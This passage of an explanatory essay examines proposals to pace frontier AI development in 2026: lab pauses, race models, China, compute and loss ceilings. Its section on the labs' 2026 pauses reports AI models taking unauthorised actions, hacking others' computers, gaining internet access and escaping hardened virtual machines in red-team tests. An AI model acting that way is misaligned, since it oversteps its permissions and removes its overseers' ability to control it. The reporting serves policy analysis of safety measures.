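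Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, estimated the effect with a computer model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he called generous. In the median result, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. He called both figures highly uncertain.

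Anthropic also volunteered two smaller measures, an experimental 14-day wait and a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the lab's research would continue. He thought this figure was slightly too low. These measures resemble a careful lab slowing down alone, but they are too small to make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier or to gain the world much time.

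A compulsory wait's effect on leads would depend on how Congress wrote the rule. If every lab had to wait after each of its own big improvements, the order of the labs would probably stay the same. If the rule covered only models beyond the existing frontier, the leader would wait while its rivals caught up, as under the capability ceiling in the two-lab example.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how to pace AI development. Amodei wants the authorities to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing power that labs may use for AI research. He thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies. A cap is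 easier to check than a claim about safety, but lifting it suddenly could release the overhang that Stein-Perlman warned about.

### What a careful lab's lead is for

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

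He also says that Anthropic's "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when new employees say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this approach works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

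Amodei would use a lead differently from Stein-Perlman, who in 2023 wanted the careful lab in front so that it could slow down near the end. Amodei wants the careful lab in front partly because others copy the leader, and each month it spends waiting may reduce that influence. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, and that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind.

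Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that last concession undermines the strategy, because a lab that can set an example from second or joint first place has less reason to push the frontier forward. He argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, Anthropic draws other labs into both races, which is a bad trade if the safety standard at the top is "still woefully inadequate". He likes the recruitment method but suspects that candidates may praise a practice merely to fit in, which would mislead the other company about the practice's importance.

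Whether the exchange is bad depends on how much a leader speeds up the others and how much influence it would lose by dropping back. Amodei's story about recruits is some evidence that safety practices spread, but it doesn't show how large either effect is. A lab that believed Amodei's case for slower progress could test this by giving up first place for a while.

### Who gains from a slower frontier

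A slowdown that preserves labs' leads also preserves their market positions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also attacks the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, who are effective only because serious government penalties back them.

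Stein-Perlman's framework gives no grounds to dismiss the objection that pacing entrenches the leading labs, because it counts having a small number of secure leading labs as an advantage. Critics call this entrenchment because they don't trust those labs. To answer them, supporters of pacing have to show that the leading labs are more careful than the companies pacing would keep out.

Some kinds of pacing would also weaken the leaders. A ceiling that restricts only the most capable models lets competitors catch up, whereas compulsory audits and evaluators cost every lab money and are easiest for a rich lab to afford. Some critics expect pacing to entrench Anthropic and others expect it to let another lab take the lead. Which of them is right depends on the rule.

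Amodei answers the charge of self-interest partly by saying that Anthropic has long argued for regulation despite accusations of "regulatory capture", which means bending rules to suit the companies they govern. His November outline also addresses part of Karpf's complaint, because it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. Mowshowitz reports with approval that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules. Until a law passes, however, the evaluators' role depends on the company's promise. Karpf's argument is a good reason to have someone other than Amodei set the pace, but it doesn't justify a fast one.

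### If a year or two isn't enough

Lifland calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which Lifland takes to imply that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland disagrees because he thinks very small risks require many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to speed up their work.

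So he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard for an international deal. Two models for it are Plan S, which dates from November 2025, and Plan A, a proposal by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* credits two of the people involved in Plan A, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, with strong records of prediction. American labs would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race whatever happened. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

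The first stage is the US moratorium, which Stein-Perlman called bad unless it is short and followed by strong rules. The second stage is his strong global treaty. The fallback fits none of the seven scenarios because it combines a domestic slowdown, which uses up the lead, with measures against China, which lengthen it.

The main risk is that the first stage uses up the lead the fallback depends on. If the United States is eight months ahead and pauses for six months of unsuccessful talks, its labs have only two months left in which to go slowly. China would also have a reason to prolong the talks. The risk is greater if the talks take years, as nuclear arms control negotiations do, a comparison David Manheim makes.

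How much that matters depends on how long safety work takes. If it takes many years, eight months would not be enough anyway, so little is lost by spending most of them to improve the chance of a deal. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, eight months are a large part of the time needed, and a failed negotiation would be a serious loss. People therefore disagree about pausing mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is, and partly because they make different guesses about whether an American pause would impress China. Carlsmith, who also wants restraint, is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more pessimistic about restraint between countries.

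### What China would accept

The first Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" intended to curb China's AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026). The Global Times added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. China's commerce ministry saw the essay as evidence that the United States wanted technological hegemony.

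Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of the telecoms industry, complained that Amodei accepts the eventual need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both critics have interests as obvious as Anthropic's, but Xiang has identified a real difficulty. Export controls give American labs more time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to doubt that a shared slowdown is intended to apply to both countries.

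Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. In November he still wanted both cooperation on safety and strict export controls. As Mowshowitz summarises his answer, the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This argument supports short delays, such as a 90-day wait, much better than the many years of delay that Lifland wants.

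Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how much the lead is worth. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant, it's unclear why the United States would still control it. President Trump took the opposite view two days after Amodei's essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and dismissing the calls to slow down.

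In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bargain for a mutual deal. So far the two governments have agreed on less. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help each side learn of an accident but would not slow AI development in either country.

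## How long leads last and what leading labs do with them

A lead protects the world only if it is long enough for the necessary safety work and the leading lab is willing to give it up to do that work. A simple mathematical model of an AI race suggests that labs with shorter leads are less willing, because being careful is more likely to let a rival overtake them.

### A race in which safety costs speed

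In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions therefore slow a team down, much as the alignment tax does.

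A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its chance of success would be slightly less than s − Δ. If the second team stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the second team, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is better for the second team only when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that, without giving the second team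 a reason to race, and in equilibrium it does.

At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead is enough for total safety. So in this model labs can make up for a short lead by trusting each other more.

Extra teams raise the chance of disaster because they shrink the typical gap between the top two. When µ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This supports Stein-Perlman's warning about multipolarity.

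In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster with two teams falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. That is an argument against labs publishing measurements of their progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did late in 2026. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust harder, and that teams could agree to be safer than they would be at the model's equilibrium. A lab that publishes its progress to reach such an agreement may still reduce the risk.

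All teams in the model have the same preferences, so no lab is inherently more cautious than another, and the winner's safety depends on the size of its lead, not on who holds it. The model also leaves out time. Uniform slowing that left Δ unchanged would achieve nothing in the model, because teams don't learn more about safety by waiting or benefit from each other's safety research. The paper lists other refinements it omits, including vague knowledge of rivals' capabilities, enmity that varies between pairs of teams, and uncertainty about how safe each team is.

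It also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety. A real lab could instead use the lead to earn more money or get further ahead, and only its conduct can show which it prefers.

### What the labs gave up in 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training for safety reasons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to follow, because its guardrails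 prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. That is a better rule than a fixed number of weeks, because the pause lasts until the work is done.

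OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company then moved frontier training offline and had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found, among other things, new paths to the internet and escapes from hardened virtual machines.

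Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. Unlike the earlier pauses, this one did not follow a particular accident.

These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model, in which labs with close rivals take almost no precautions. But a lab whose agents break into other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. The pauses were also short and partial, and two close competitors made them within a few months of each other, so neither fell far behind the other. Axios said in both reports that neither company was stopping.

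OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The harm may have been smaller than usual, because chips that weren't training a model could serve customers instead. Shortly before the September pause, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

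On 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The ranking doesn't show how much the pauses hurt either company's competitive position, because both had paused and nobody knows how their models would have compared otherwise. It also covers released models, which may have finished much of their training before the pauses began. Anthropic's six-week delay came even later and could affect only a future model.

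Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this is a very demanding condition. A lab might need another six months to make one model safe and still believe that the general problem is solvable, so his statement doesn't commit Anthropic to taking those six months while its rivals carry on.

OpenAI wants conditions that apply to everyone, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Siddiqui reports that in September Altman told employees he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI has not yet specified the first threshold or how a lab would pass it.

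The two leading labs have accepted delays of weeks on their own after something went wrong, but they want other labs to join them before they accept delays of months. This gives some support to Stein-Perlman's hope that leading labs would slow down together in crunch time, and less support to protecting one careful lab's lead in the expectation that the lab will eventually use it to slow down alone.

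### Whether the leaders are the careful ones

Stein-Perlman thought in 2023 that the heads of the leading labs seemed reasonable. Outsiders had better evidence by October 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

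If a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, that protection weakens each time the lab improves its models. Such a lab needs to use its lead to develop better safeguards before it reaches critical systems. METR's review gives little reason to think Anthropic has already done so.

Outsiders also have trouble publishing what they learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". By Stein-Perlman's reasoning this secrecy is good, because it protects the lead without speeding up the leader. But it also prevents rivals and governments from checking the reasons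 for METR's conclusions, which they may need to do before they agree to slow down too.

Yoshua Bengio went further in October and urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier labs. If many of them did, a leading lab could keep its position while losing the people most likely to insist on using it for safety. Its lead would then be less useful for safety, even though it would look the same to outsiders.

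The evidence of 2026 is a good reason to doubt that the leading labs are careful enough, but it doesn't show that they are less careful than the labs behind them. Stein-Perlman's argument depends only on that comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed accidents and given evaluators access, so people know more about their failings. A lab that disclosed nothing could have a better reputation even if its record were worse. The evidence is therefore much less useful for judging whether the world would be safer if another lab overtook them.

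### What an eight-month lead amounts to

The lead of American labs over Chinese ones is easier to estimate. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported in May 2026 that, according to a US Commerce Department analysis, the leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was only about eight months behind the American frontier. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up some kind of protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, the lead also gives the United States leverage in negotiations, and it would have less if it used up the lead before the talks.

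An eight-month lead represents more progress when AI is improving faster. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes the leader's time horizon about 4.7 times as long as the follower's. If the leader's were 24 hours, the follower's would be about five hours. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead, the leader's would be only about 2.2 times as long.

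By the same arithmetic, if OpenAI had stopped all research for the 11 days of its September pause, its next model's time horizon would have been about 7% shorter on a given date. A complete six-week stop would have made it about 23% shorter. The real losses were surely smaller, as Lifland's estimate that the six-week delay set progress back by a few days suggests. Eleven days is less than a twentieth of an eight-month lead. The American labs could slow down far more than they have before a Chinese lab overtook them, provided they did it together.

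The conversion is rough, though. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the Commerce Department did not derive its eight months from time horizons. A model could be eight months behind on one set of tests and four or twelve behind on another. The calculation also assumes that leader and follower improve at the same rate, which would not hold if one of them slowed down.

The rate of progress also varies. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how well they predict text before any reinforcement learning, with lower being better. The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An eight-month gap is a difference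 of 0.015 at the old rate and 0.10 at the new rate. A gap that seemed unimportant in 2024 may therefore separate much more unequal models now. However, these figures come from one company's code, and a lower loss does not translate directly into a longer time horizon.

A comparison of released models understates the American lead if American labs keep their best models unreleased for longer than Chinese labs do. Faisal notes that the lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve is a system the company uses internally.

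For safety work, the length of a lead in months may matter more than the size of the capability gap. When progress is faster, a lead of the same length puts the leader's models further ahead of the follower's, but it gives the safety team no more time before the follower catches up. Unless AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, an eight-month lead allows less safety work per unit of capability than it used to.

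The national figure is also the most favourable one. Leads between American labs are probably much shorter, and a careful lab acting alone can use only its own lead.

### Better algorithms, ceilings and catching up

Many plans to slow AI rely on limiting computing power, because authorities can count chips. Such limits may not be enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that improvements in algorithms have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a cap at that level would not have blocked them.

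Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If that requirement fell to a quarter each year, then after two years a training run at a fixed ceiling on computing power would achieve what had originally required 16 times as much. To hold capabilities constant, regulators would have to know this rate and cut the ceiling to a quarter of its previous level every year.

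This changes the example of the two labs and the ceiling, in which the cautious lab had to wait at a fixed level of capability while its rival caught up. If the ceiling is on computing power instead, a leader that can keep improving its algorithms doesn't have to wait and may keep some or all of its lead, but the world gains less time.

Setting a minimum pretraining loss would come closer to limiting what a model can do. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November that labs agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach set milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan supports sharing the data but thinks loss alone is a poor limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Faisal gives figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's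 version of an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Labs under such a limit would also keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that these algorithms could leak or be stolen. If the limit then disappeared, or a lab broke it, capabilities might jump to nearly where they would have been without it. This is Stein-Perlman's overhang again, with algorithms in place of chips. History is less reassuring here, because a lab that already has the better method doesn't need to build factories or recruit investors before using it.

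They still favour the proposal, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from a later rush, but they would like it much more if it also restricted the search for better algorithms.

One way to do that is to limit the computing power that labs spend on research, as Lifland also suggests. Tadepalli (2026) offers some support in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra chips that the company would have devoted to experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so halving a lab's research compute slows its software progress by 27%. The lab could offset this by getting about 1.8 times as much work out of its human and AI researchers, so this limit would also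 need tightening as AI improved.

A lead in algorithms is less secure in one respect than a lead in data centres, because a rival can steal an idea or hire someone who knows it. An eight-month lead that consists mostly of secrets could therefore shrink suddenly. This risk helps explain Anthropic's redactions, and any plan to slow down and stay ahead needs good security to guard against it.

A stolen algorithm may be of limited use to a follower with few chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes improvements whose value depends on the size of the training run. In its example, a new algorithm is worth as much as doubling the computing power in a run of 10^15 operations, but as much as a thousandfold increase in a run of 10^25. If much of recent progress is of this kind,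 a lab with little computing power can neither discover the best methods through small experiments nor gain much from copying them. Export controls would then protect a lead even when secrets leak, but only against rivals that can't get the chips. A well-equipped American competitor that learned the same secret could benefit fully right away.
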